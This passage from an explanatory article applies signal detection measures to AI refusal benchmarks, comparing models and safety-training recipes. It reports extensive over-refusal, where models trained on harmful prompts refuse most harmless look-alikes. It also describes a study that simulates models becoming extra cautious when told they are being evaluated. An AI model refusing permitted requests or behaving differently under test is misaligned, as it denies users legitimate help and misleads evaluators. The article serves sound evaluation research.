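Prompts made their target behavior more common but did not guarantee it. Refusals rose from 15.5% of answers under the other prompt families to 20.8% under Refuse prompts, and Answer prompts raised compliance from 43.0% to 49.0%. Clarify prompts had the largest effect in percentage points, raising clarifying questions from 32.3% to 47.4%. Safe help rose from 2.77% to 6.75% under prompts targeting it, and hierarchy preservation rose from 1.32% to 9.12%. Source isolation stayed below 1% even under prompts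 targeting it.

The judge's labeling also affects the d′ results. The judge was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, that received each answer without the question. It counted an answer as a refusal only if the model declined without offering a concrete safe alternative. If a model declined to explain a crime and suggested something lawful instead, the judge labeled the answer safe help, which counts as a non-refusal in d′. XSTest's annotators would have called many such answers full refusals. Some of the d′ differences between models therefore probably reflect how they decline. A human rater agreed with the final labels on only 72 of 105 answers, and most of the disagreements involved safe help.

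#### The frontier models' small samples

Because of the cost, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 28 to 30 XSTest questions per system prompt. Their d′ values were 3.14, 2.88 and 4.08, but these are a poor basis for ranking them. Only eight of the 28 questions that all 13 models shared were unsafe. In a single run through the 28, a perfect score gives a d′ of 3.57 after the correction, and missing one unsafe question lowers it to 2.95. Gemini's 4.08 exceeds 3.57 because the researchers pooled answers to the same questions under different system prompts, which raises the maximum possible d′ without adding new questions.

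The main finding doesn't depend on these three models. Gupta and Tanwisuth repeated the analysis on the ten fully tested models, and again on all 13 with only the 28 shared questions. Both times, prompt family and clarity affected c more than d′, although the values of d′ changed with the questions.

### Moving the threshold by training

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* whether training can change one quantity without the other. They studied models' judgments about whether an action is warranted, so the results apply to refusals only by analogy.

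The researchers built FLIPACT, a set of 1,880 yes-or-no questions about using a tool in a physical situation. For example, a humidifier helps in a very dry room but does harm in a dangerously wet one. Both questions require the same knowledge, and only the state of the room changes the answer. A fixed rule scores each action from −3 to +3 by how much closer it brings the room to normal, and "yes" is correct when the score is above zero. The researchers plotted how often a model says yes against that score. The steepness of the curve is the model's sensitivity, their counterpart to d′, and the score at which it says yes half the time is its criterion.

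Across 44 open models, sensitivity generally rose with size within a family, but size did not determine the criterion. Two releases of Mistral Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10. The first was much too reluctant to approve an action and the second was too willing, so the criterion can change a lot between versions of one product.

Dong and colleagues then deliberately moved the criterion, first by steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations without changing its weights. On When2Call, a benchmark of when to use software tools, steering raised one Mistral model's share of tool calls from 37% to 55% and lowered its criterion, c, from 0.39 to −0.13. Next they trained four models to imitate their own steered copies, which put the change into the weights. This moved the criterion without significantly changing sensitivity. A random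 pattern of the same strength did not have this effect. The shift carried over to six other benchmarks, where accuracy improved for models that had been too reluctant and fell for those that had been too willing.

Training on the correct answers, by contrast, raised sensitivity (d′) and also shifted the criterion (c). Fine-tuning can therefore change how readily a model acts while leaving its judgment roughly the same, and even training that improves judgment is likely to shift the criterion too. A developer who finds that d′ has risen still has to check whether c has changed.

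### Claude Opus 5.5 and other Claude models

Anthropic reported a change of this kind in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5. In tests with security-related coding requests, the model helped with legitimate tasks most often and refused malicious ones least often of all the models the company compared.

The requests go to the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, 61 prompts break its usage policy, for example by asking for malware or covert monitoring software. Another 61 are sensitive but permitted, such as requests to test a website for vulnerabilities. The company runs each prompt 10 times, without the additional safeguards it may apply in its products.

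When every failure to help with a permitted task is counted as a refusal, Opus 5.5 had the lowest H and the lowest F of the models compared. Because c rises as either rate falls, Opus 5.5 also had the highest c, meaning it was the least ready to refuse, regardless of its discriminability.

The change in d′ depends on very few answers. Claude Opus 5 refused 83.6% of malicious requests and helped with 99.7% of permitted ones, for a d′ of 3.73. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that Opus 5.5 refused 81.0% of malicious requests. If Opus 5.5 also helped with 99.7% of permitted requests, which means two failures in 610 runs, its d′ is 3.63, slightly worse than Opus 5's. With one failure it is 3.82, and with none it is about 4.0 after the correction. The test also changes between reports. Claude Mythos 5.1's refusal rate was 90.3% in its system card and 88.5% on the Hub a month later,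 a difference of 1.8 points, compared with 2.6 points between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

Anthropic gives both rates for six other models, which is enough for the full calculation. The first four rows come from the Fable 5.1 card and the last two from the Hub.

| Model | H | F | d′ | c | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 1.6% | 3.44 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 1.0% | 3.65 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
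| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 0.3% | 3.73 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 3.1% | 3.19 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 1.1% | 3.30 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 11.3% | 1.64 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

The two Haiku models are a clear case of better detection. Haiku 5.5 refuses far more malicious requests than Haiku 4.5 and fails on far fewer permitted ones, and its d′ is twice as high. A tester who looked only at the malicious requests would have seen H rise by 18 points and might have attributed this to caution, even though c also rose.

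Sonnet 5 changed in the opposite direction from Opus 5.5. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. Since both rates rose, its c must have fallen. Its d′ may also have risen, if the gain on malicious requests was large enough.

Opus 5 has the highest d′ in the table but ties for the second-lowest J, because small differences near the ceiling change d′ a lot. Mythos 5 failed to help in about six of 610 permitted runs and Opus 5 in two. That difference of four runs adds 0.42 to Opus 5's d′, as much as refusing about 50 more malicious requests would have. Since each prompt runs 10 times, all four could come from a single prompt. J weights every answer within a category equally, so Opus 5's lower refusal rate reduces its J in full proportion. Neither measure accounts for how much worse it is to write malware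 for a criminal than to turn away a security tester.

### Objections to d′ and c

The formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. Harmful requests may well vary more than harmless ones, since they range from blunt to carefully disguised. If so, d′ changes a little whenever the threshold moves, even if detection stays the same. Update A's d′ was 0.07 lower than the old version's. If the harmful curve is 1.27 times as wide as the harmless one, both versions lie on the same ROC curve and A detects harm exactly as well as before. So a small change in d′ is weak evidence about detection when c changes a lot. Gupta and Tanwisuth make the same assumption, and they acknowledge that they calculated their ROC curves from the formula instead of moving a threshold. When H rises and F falls, as with Update B and Haiku 5.5, the widths don't matter, because moving the threshold shifts H and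 F in the same direction.

Both quantities also depend on the prompts the tester chose. Suppose the old version is tested on a new set of harmless prompts that sound more alarming, so that their curve lies one standard deviation higher. F rises from 4% to 23%, d′ falls from 3.80 to 2.80 and c falls from −0.15 to −0.65, although neither the model nor its threshold has changed. For this reason, Dong and colleagues warn against comparing criteria across benchmarks and built a scale with a fixed zero. No such scale exists for refusals. Testers can still compare two versions on identical prompts if they limit their claims to prompts of that sort.

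Safe completions are harder to handle, because d′ allows only two kinds of response. If a new version turns 20 of the old version's 196 correct refusals on XSTest into safe completions, d′ falls from 3.80 to 2.93. That drop would normally mean the model had become much worse at recognizing harm, even though here it only found safe ways to help. The theory requires the same definition of a refusal for harmful and harmless requests, so a tester can't count a safe completion as a success on both. A tester can instead calculate d′ twice, first counting only outright refusals as refusals and then counting everything short of a full answer. If the new version has the higher d′ both times, its advantage doesn't depend on how safe completions are counted. This works less well for clarifying questions, which are hard to place on a scale from refusing to helping.

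Finally, people disagree about which requests are harmful, and those disagreements affect d′ more as models improve. If five of 250 prompts labeled harmless are really harmful, a model that correctly refuses only those five has an F of 2%. With H at 99%, its d′ can't exceed 4.38, barely above Update B's. *RefusalBench* reduces the role of opinion by taking its labels from outside sources. It uses public databases of human drug targets and pathogen proteins to build groups of three prompts that describe the same laboratory task and differ only in the biological target and its regulatory risk class.

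Two versions tested on the same prompts share the same labeling errors, so the errors partly cancel when the versions are compared. They don't cancel if the developer changed its rules between versions. For example, if the developer now allows harm-reduction advice about drugs but the test still labels those requests as harmful, the new version's H and d′ will both fall because it follows the new rules. Scoring both versions under the old rules and again under the new ones shows how much of the fall comes from the rule change.

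## Whether refusing more harm means refusing more of everything

Many safety researchers describe safety training as a trade-off in which a model refuses more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. In signal detection theory terms, they expect training to lower the model's criterion, c, without much improving its discriminability, d′.

The claim has two versions. The first is that training a model to refuse more harmful requests raises its benign-refusal rate, F. The second is that, across available models, those that refuse harmful requests more often also refuse harmless ones more often.

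Either claim can be true while the other is false. Training could raise both rates in every model, but the models with the highest harmful-refusal rate, H, might not have the highest F if some developers start with models that are much better at recognizing harm. Company policy could also produce the correlation between models, because a cautious developer's models would refuse more of everything than a permissive developer's, even if both could train their models to detect harm better. A developer comparing two versions of its own model needs to know what training does, and a correlation between models is only indirect evidence of that.

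### Training on harmful prompts alone

The best evidence about training comes from experiments that train copies of one model on different data and give them all the same test. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, did this with Meta's Llama 3 8B. They started with 5,000 harmful prompts disguised as role-play or hypothetical questions, sampled 64 of the model's answers to each, and kept the 2,388 prompts that sometimes but not always produced a harmful answer. They trained one copy of the model on the hardest half of these prompts and another on a random half, using the model's own safe answers as targets. They also trained control copies on ordinary harmless prompts to show what fine-tuning does by itself.

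The table gives results on test prompts from WildJailbreak, the collection that also supplied the training prompts. Attack success is the share of disguised harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. The look-alikes use the same role-play style but ask for something harmless. The d′ and c columns are calculated by counting every answer that was not harmful as a refusal, which is an approximation because some of those answers were probably safe completions.

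| Training data | Attack success | Look-alikes refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 1.96 | −0.22 |
| Hardest harmful prompts | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.05 | −1.51 |
| Random harmful prompts | 3.1% | 78.6% | 1.07 | −1.33 |
| Hardest harmful prompts and look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 1.66 | −0.81 |
| Random harmful prompts and look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 1.94 | −0.44 |
| Ordinary harmless prompts (control for the two mixtures) | 13.6% | 30.5% | 1.61 | −0.29 |

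Training on harmful prompts alone cut attack success to 2–3%, but the model then refused about four in five harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Lowering the original model's refusal threshold until attack success reached 2.1% would have made it refuse about 53% of them. On a second set of look-alikes, from WildGuardMix, refusals rose from 20% to 74–80%. Refusals of plain harmless questions also rose, from 4.5% to 32–36%. A control copy trained on the same number of ordinary prompts refused only 4.7% of the plain questions, so most of the new refusals came from the harmful training examples rather than from fine-tuning in general.

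López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, found an even larger shift in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They trained it to refuse about 40,000 requests for political manipulation and propaganda, then tested it on three general benchmarks of harmful requests. The average share of unsafe answers fell from 26.3% to 0.14%, which would look nearly perfect on a leaderboard, but over-refusal on XSTest's safe questions rose from 2% to 74%.

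Treating "not unsafe" as refusal again, H was 73.7% before training and 99.86% after it:

before: d′ = z(0.737) − z(0.02) = 0.64 + 2.05 = 2.69

after: d′ = z(0.9986) − z(0.74) = 2.99 − 0.64 = 2.35

Over the same training, the refusal threshold c fell from +0.71 to −1.82. By this estimate, the near-perfect safety score came entirely from refusing more questions of every kind. The untrained model could have reached the same score just by lowering its threshold, while refusing about 62% of the safe questions, compared with 74% after training.

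The approximation overstates how often the untrained model refused harmful requests, because it counts all of that model's safe completions as refusals. If the model actually refused fewer than about six in ten of them, then d′ rose a little. Different judges also scored the responses to harmful and harmless prompts. Neither problem could explain a 72-point rise in refusals of safe questions.

The content of the training data also suggests that the model learned to refuse more of everything. It contained nothing about weapons or malware, so the model had little chance to learn what makes such requests dangerous, but it could easily learn to refuse more often. López-Ávila and colleagues also tried adding general harmless prompts to the political refusals. Over-refusal on XSTest fell to 3%, but most of the safety gain disappeared too, with 20.6% of answers on the general benchmarks unsafe,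 compared with the untrained model's 26.3%. The d′ was 2.70, the same as before training.

### Why refusals spread to harmless prompts

A training step on one prompt changes the model's answers to other prompts too. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, use this to explain over-refusal. When a model trains on refusing prompt x, its probability of refusing another prompt x′ changes roughly in proportion to a similarity K:

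ΔP(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K measures how much two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way. If it is high, an update that makes the model refuse one prompt will also make it refuse the other. Lu and colleagues calculated K for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts during a model's training. The harmful prompts and their look-alikes started out very similar by this measure and stayed that way. Ordinary safety training therefore taught the model to refuse without teaching it to treat the two groups differently. For a time, the model had about a 10% probability of refusing a question about how hurricanes form.

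The same explanation predicts that a harmless prompt is more likely to be refused the more it resembles the harmful training data. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested this by removing the harm from training prompts and leaving everything else. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally. Their model refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests before safety training and 71% afterwards. When the researchers paraphrased the requests more loosely, so that they shared fewer details with the training data, the refusal rate fell to 45%.

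The wording of the training answers also affects how often a model refuses harmless questions. Safety datasets often begin every refusal with a similar apology, and Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, suspected that models learn to associate this opening with alarming words. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 256 harmful requests whose answers explained the danger but contained no refusal phrase. In one variant, they restored the phrase only for the roughly 51 requests that contained the word "shoot". The model then answered 72% of harmless questions containing "shoot", down from 88%, while its answers to harmless questions containing "kill" barely changed. Even a fixed opening that is not a refusal can make a model answer fewer harmless questions. Starting every safety answer with "Thank you for asking!" cut the share of XSTest's safe questions that the model answered from 71% to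 44%.

### Recipes that limit the cost

If refusals spread because harmful and harmless prompts resemble each other, training should include harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones. Gupta and colleagues tried this by alternating their harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes that the model had answered. On the 8B model, this reduced refusals of look-alikes from 74–84% to 30–51% across both test sets, and attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 2–3% to 5–8%.

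Whether the mixture taught the model anything about harm depends on which model it is compared with. The copy trained on random harmful prompts and look-alikes had almost the same d′ as the original model (1.94 against 1.96) and a lower c, so it had mostly become more likely to refuse. But it did better than its control. Both refused about 30% of WildJailbreak's look-alikes, while attack success was 7.9% for the mixture and 13.6% for the control. Fine-tuning on ordinary prompts had evidently made detection worse, and the mixed data offset that loss.

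That advantage did not carry over to WildGuardMix. There, attack success was 4.4% for the mixture and 5.0% for the control, but the mixture refused 39.8% of the look-alikes, compared with 24.2% for the control. A smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, still refused 52–72% of look-alikes after mixed training.

Xue and colleagues found that the choice of harmless examples can matter far more than their number. They took a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals had been largely removed and trained it on harmful requests and one of two harmless sets, either about 22,000 general instructions or 248 requests made by removing the harm from the training prompts. They then tested it on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, and on OR-Bench-Hard, the part of OR-Bench that strong models most often fail to answer correctly.

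| Harmless training data | SORRY-Bench refused or blocked (H) | OR-Bench-Hard refused (F) |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 14.3% | 16.8% |
| 22,000 general instructions | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| 248 matched requests | 92.1% | 59.2% |

The copy trained with general instructions refused harmless prompts slightly more often than harmful ones. The copy trained with matched requests could tell the two apart somewhat, but it still refused far more harmless prompts than the model did before training. This contrast probably exaggerates what a developer would gain from matched requests, because the copy trained with general instructions also refused 96% of grade-school math problems, and no developer would release it. The scoring used phrase matching, which adds some error.

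Kim and Kim reduced over-refusal without adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data. They trained models that had no previous instruction training on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, and changed only the form of the answers to the harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of XSTest's safe questions when those training answers contained both a refusal phrase and a reason, and 71% when they contained only the reason. Reasons that named the requested action, such as counterfeiting money, raised this to 80%.

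On the AdvBench benchmark, the model trained on reasons alone and the model trained with refusal phrases both complied with 2% of harmful requests. On the MaliciousInstruct benchmark, the model trained on reasons alone complied with 6%, compared with 2% for the other. If every answer that did not comply counts as a refusal, d′ rose from 1.77 to 2.61 with AdvBench as the harmful set, and from 1.77 to 2.11 with MaliciousInstruct. Average compliance on four harder sets of disguised requests was about the same for both models, at 20% and 21%. So the improvement on harmless questions did not come with a general loss of safety, although the model trained on reasons alone may be slightly worse at refusing blunt requests.

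Matched pairs give the strongest evidence that training can improve detection. López-Ávila and colleagues wrote pairs of political prompts on the same subject, one harmless and one harmful. The harmless prompt might ask what part the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, and the harmful one for an argument that the force acted maliciously. They trained the model to refuse the harmful prompts and penalized it for departing from its original answers to the harmless ones. On 1,539 new pairs, adding the harmless prompts to the training data cut refusals of harmless prompts (F) from 32.9% to 4.2% and refusals of harmful prompts (H) from 91.9% to 87.7%, raising d′ from 1.84 to 2.89. The percentages are true refusal rates from a single judge.

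The gain was limited to politics. The next table compares three recipes after 12 passes through the training data, with results averaged over two runs for each recipe. The recipes also differ slightly in how the researchers produced the refusals and the general harmless answers.

| Training data | Unsafe answers, general benchmarks | XSTest over-refusal | H, political pairs | F, political pairs | d′, political pairs |
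|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political refusals only | 0.2% | 70.0% | 95.6% | 63.6% | 1.36 |
| Refusals and general harmless prompts | 20.6% | 3.0% | 89.8% | 31.0% | 1.77 |
| Refusals, general harmless prompts and matched prompts | 19.0% | 9.0% | 87.4% | 1.8% | 3.24 |

On the political pairs, d′ more than doubled from the first recipe to the last. On the general benchmarks and XSTest, the same three recipes give d′ values of 2.34, 2.70 and 2.22, none of them meaningfully above the untrained model's 2.69. The model got better at telling harmful political requests from harmless ones, but this did not help it distinguish requests for malware from harmless questions about killing a Python process. Gupta and colleagues' results on WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix fit the same pattern, in which refusals spread well beyond the training data but the ability to discriminate did not.

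Mixing helpful examples into refusal training can improve refusal rates on both harmful and harmless prompts. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, tested five models on 1,254 harmful and 10,823 harmless Arabic prompts. When trained on refusals alone, three models were refusing 80% of harmless prompts within 10 training steps, and the other two within 30. The researchers then added helpful examples and searched for the best mix for each model. The chosen versions refused 90–93% of harmful prompts and 14–23% of harmless ones.

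After training, d′ was higher in all five, by 0.16 to 1.14. In ALLaM and Fanar, H rose and F fell, which is a clear gain in detection. In the other three, F roughly doubled and d′ rose by only 0.16 to 0.42, so part of their improvement could come from the assumption of equally wide curves. Zbib and colleagues also chose the proportions using the same prompts they report results on, which makes the chosen versions look somewhat better than they would on new prompts.

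A further round of preference training mostly moved the threshold, and not always in the same direction. It lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's H from 92.4% to 89.5% and its F from 18.6% to 13.7%, but raised Llama 3 8B's H from 92.8% to 96.2% and its F from 22.0% to 31.3%. d′ changed by only about 0.03 in both models. Developers can't assume a method that made one model more permissive will do the same to another.

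Lu and colleagues propose adding a stage before refusal training that pushes apart the model's internal representations of harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes. They report that later safety training then causes less over-refusal. However, they used 250 harmless look-alikes from XSTest for this stage, so a good XSTest score afterwards is weak evidence that the model can handle new ones.

### Differences between models

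When Justin Cui and colleagues introduced OR-Bench in 2024, they found that models that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. They measured the refusal rates of a few dozen models on OR-Bench's toxic prompts and on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of about 1,300 harmless prompts. The rank correlation between the two rates was nearly 0.9.

Two years later, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models for over-refusal on harmless prompts and for harmful compliance, the share of toxic prompts that get an unsafe answer. The two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.03. If models traded one for the other, the correlation would be strongly negative.

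Some pairs of models in the audit don't fit a fixed trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. On OR-Bench, Llama 3 8B refused 11.1% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of toxic ones. Qwen 2.5 7B had a similar unsafe rate, 0.2%, but refused only 0.8% of harmless prompts. Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both measures, refusing 40.7% of harmless prompts and giving unsafe answers to 11.7% of toxic ones.

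The audit also includes successive versions of the same models. From Qwen 1.5 7B to Qwen 2 7B, harmful compliance fell from 4.3% to 0.3%, while over-refusal rose from 0.9% to 2.9%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, over-refusal fell to 0.8% and the model kept the gain in safety. Between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, over-refusal fell from 11.1% to 3.7%, and the small rise in harmful compliance was within the margin of error. The developers changed much more than the safety training between these releases, but the results show that a new version can be safer without over-refusing more.

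The largest study of the question supports Cui and colleagues more than it supports the audit. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study with the UK AI Security Institute, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They used item response theory to estimate each model's level on each benchmark from the difficulty and discrimination of the prompts it passed. They then looked for a small number of underlying factors that could explain the levels of the 134 models with complete data.

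One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers named the three factors after the benchmarks most closely tied to them:

- Refusal strictness covers HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a set of harmful requests in literary and other unusual styles. OR-Bench-Hard sits at the opposite end.
- Truthfulness covers TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that models should decline.
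- Contextual harm covers AdvBench and a set of health questions.

A higher score on OR-Bench-Hard means that a model answers more of the harmless prompts. These scores had correlations of between −0.67 and −0.77 with scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, so models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too. Squaring the correlations shows that OR-Bench-Hard shares about 45% to 59% of its variance across models with each of the other two benchmarks. The unshared variance is large enough that a model could be strict about harm and still answer harmless questions.

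AdvBench and the health questions did not show the same trade-off. This may mean that some kinds of harm are easier to refuse selectively, but the third factor is the least certain part of the study. One statistical test and one measure of fit supported only two factors. AdvBench and the health questions are also the only two of the eight benchmarks that use phrase matching to score answers, which may partly explain why they go together.

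Averaging HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard hides this trade-off, as do the combined scores for OR-Bench and XSTest. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score so that all three scores measure strictness. This raised the rank correlation between the combined result from 25 prompts and the full result from 0.79 to 0.96. The reversed average measures strictness more clearly, but a high value is no longer good in itself.

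They also tested how few prompts are enough to estimate a score. When each prompt depended on the model's previous answers, about ten were enough to rank models on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard almost as the full benchmark does, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. A developer could therefore check both F and H throughout training with few prompts, although shortening a saturated benchmark would not fix the saturation.

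### Extra caution and changed models behind an API

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also used item response theory to check whether a model had changed its behavior for a test. They simulated such changes with a system prompt that told a model it was under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every HarmBench prompt in some runs, and in others only to the model's weakest category of harm or only when a trigger phrase appeared.

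The first check tests whether the pattern of answers is plausible for a model at the estimated level. A model that refuses the most deceptive requests but answers blunt ones would stand out. With the cutoff set to flag 10% of unaltered models, the check caught 90% of the runs in which the model was cautious in one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout, because such a model looks like one that is naturally stricter.

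Uniform caution raised a model's estimated level on HarmBench by a median of 1.69 units. For a prompt with a discrimination of 1, this raises the chance of refusal from 50% to 84%. A tester with only HarmBench scores would conclude that the model had become much safer, although the only change was an instruction to be careful. Comparing the new estimate with an earlier one, using 40 prompts, detected 84% of these cases, but it does not show what caused the change.

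The third check tests for changes in models that outsiders can use only through a company's paid API. A provider can replace or alter a model without changing its name, so the researchers compared new answers to 500 chosen prompts with answers stored earlier. They correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. The method could not separate two catalog entries that seemed to be the same model under different names.

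One model changed substantially but kept the same name. Its results on 33.6% of TruthfulQA questions differed from those of two months earlier. The researchers had expected about 2% to differ by chance. Anyone who compares versions through an API without a snapshot needs to check for such changes.

Ordinary variation can be large too. With a stable judge, models' results differed from their own earlier results on a median of 2.8% of prompts. With TruthfulQA's judge, which scores how closely an answer resembles reference answers, the median was 25%. Testers therefore have to measure this variation for each benchmark and judge before concluding that a model has changed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not test their checks on a model trained to evade them.

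### Why the correlations disagree

The formulas for d′ and c show what a correlation between models can reveal. Rearranged, they give

z(H) = d′/2 − c

z(F) = −d′/2 − c

A difference in c moves both refusal rates in the same direction, while a difference in d′ moves them in opposite directions. If d′ and c vary independently from model to model, the correlation between z(H) and z(F) is

r = [Var(c) − Var(d′)/4] / [Var(c) + Var(d′)/4]

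A correlation of 0.7 means Var(c) is about 5.7 times as large as Var(d′)/4, so the models differ mainly in how readily they refuse. A correlation of zero means the two terms are equal. Two studies can therefore get very different correlations just by testing different models, even if training affects every model in the same way. A developer also can't use the correlation to predict what the next round of training will do.

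The audit's sample probably varied more in d′. It included small models for particular languages and regions, all tested in English, and some of them were poor at recognizing harm. Removing a single model, Airavata, also changes the correlation on the audit's OR-Bench results from close to zero to about −0.38. With so few models, even −0.38 could be due to chance.

The harmless prompts also differed. OR-Bench-Hard contains prompts that strong models had wrongly refused, so it separates strict models from permissive ones well. The audit's margins of error imply that it used OR-Bench's full collection, and most models refused fewer than 10% of those prompts. The audit's results on harmful prompts showed a ceiling effect. Five models gave no unsafe answers to OR-Bench's toxic prompts, and four more gave unsafe answers to fewer than 0.5% of them. Over-refusal among these nine models ranged from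 0.2% to 11.1%, but their safety scores had almost no room to vary with it.

Scoring also explains some of the disagreement. Cui and colleagues counted refusals of harmful prompts, while Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe answers. A safe completion lowers the refusal count without raising the count of unsafe answers. Models that prefer safe completions refuse few prompts of either kind, so they would strengthen the correlation between refusals of harmful and harmless prompts but weaken the correlation between over-refusal and unsafe answers.

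Harmful compliance is also harder to judge than over-refusal. The rates from the audit's two judge models had a correlation of 0.99 for over-refusal but only 0.36 for harmful compliance, mostly because the judges rated answers with disclaimers or indirect help differently. Random measurement errors pull correlations towards zero. If the judges' disagreement were entirely random, the standard correction would change the correlation of −0.38 without Airavata to about −0.64, close to the −0.67 to −0.77 that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found. Some of the disagreement surely comes from consistent differences in strictness, so the correction is only a rough guide.

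## Harder and held-out test tiers

Nine of the models in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit gave almost no unsafe answers, and testers need harder prompts to tell such models apart. Many safety benchmarks therefore sort their prompts into tiers with stated levels of difficulty or risk. A held-out tier contains test items that the developer keeps out of training and tuning. But testers use "harder" to mean at least four things, and a new model version can improve on one while staying the same on the others.

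### Four kinds of difficulty

Some hard prompts test recognition, the ability to tell that a request is harmful. Others test persistence, meaning whether the model keeps refusing a request it can recognize as harmful.

| Kind of difficulty | What makes the prompt hard | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Subtler harm | Seeing the harmful purpose takes expert knowledge or careful reading | Recognition |
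| Closeness to the harmless boundary | The topic is openly sensitive, and a detail decides whether the request is allowed | Recognition |
| Adversarial pressure | The user adds pretexts or tricks meant to defeat the model's safety training | Persistence |
| Longer conversations | The request develops over many messages | Either, depending on the design |

The virology questions that Qwen3.6 Max answered despite its near-perfect HELM Safety scores are an example of subtler harm. Some adversarial prompts both disguise the request and press for an answer, so they test whether a model can recognize a harmful request and whether it keeps refusing under pressure. Testers can separate the two by also making the same request plainly. If a model refuses the plain request and the same request inside an obvious trick, but complies on the fifth attempt, its weakness is to repeated pressure.

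OpenAI tests long conversations in two ways. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model in September, describes conversations about self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals harmful intent, so the model has to recognize it from signs across the conversation. In another test, automated attackers read the model's answers and adjust their strategy over several turns. The model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts.

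Requiring n safe answers in a row moves scores away from the ceiling. If each answer is safe with probability q and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing is qⁿ. Two versions that give safe answers 99% and 99.5% of the time would pass 61% and 78% of 50-attempt trials. A developer would need about 110 harmful goals per version to detect that difference with 80% power, compared with 4,700 prompts tried once each. That means fewer prompts to write, but 110 goals with 50 attempts each still require about 5,500 answers. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers adapt and some goals are easier to reach than others, so the true numbers will differ.

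A developer can also raise a persistence score by making the model refuse more readily. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing jailbreak resistance get worse. If the adjustment made the models stricter, as seems likely, part of any recovery on adversarial prompts would come from refusing more requests.

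### Why each harmful tier needs a matched harmless one

Take the old version from the earlier examples, which refuses 98% of ordinary harmful requests and 4% of ordinary harmless ones. On a subtler harmful tier, whose curve lies one standard deviation lower, it refuses only 85%. Its developer then lowers the refusal threshold by half a standard deviation, and the rate on the subtle tier rises to 94%. The apparent cost depends on which harmless prompts the developer uses:

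| Harmless prompts | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions (curve two standard deviations lower than ordinary test prompts) | 0.01% | 0.06% |
| Ordinary test prompts | 4% | 11% |
| Prompts close to the boundary (curve one standard deviation higher) | 23% | 40% |

The update seems to gain nine points without any loss when the harmless prompts are everyday questions, but it loses 17 points when they are close to the boundary with harmful ones. Pairing a harder harmful tier with an easy harmless one will therefore make broader refusal look like better detection of harmful prompts.

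The harmless prompts in each tier must also match the harmful ones in the kind of difficulty. A tier of expert laboratory questions needs equally technical questions with a harmless purpose, and a tier of long conversations needs long, sensitive conversations that end in a legitimate request. Adversarial prompts need harmless requests in the same style. Testing only plain questions would have missed most of the damage in Gupta, Shah and Zhang's model, which refused far more harmless prompts in the style of its training data than plain ones.

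*FORTRESS* (2025), by Christina Knight and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, pairs each adversarial prompt about national security and public safety with a benign one. Its leaderboard, run by Scale Labs, reports one score for potentially harmful content and another for refusals of benign requests. In the original results, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest risk score, 78.05, and the lowest over-refusal score, 0.06. OpenAI's o1 scored 21.69 for risk and 5.2 for over-refusal. The harmful prompts alone would have shown o1's lower risk but not its higher rate of refusing benign requests.

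### What holding items out protects against

Once a benchmark's prompts are public, they can end up in training data, and a model can learn the right response to each one without getting better at anything else.

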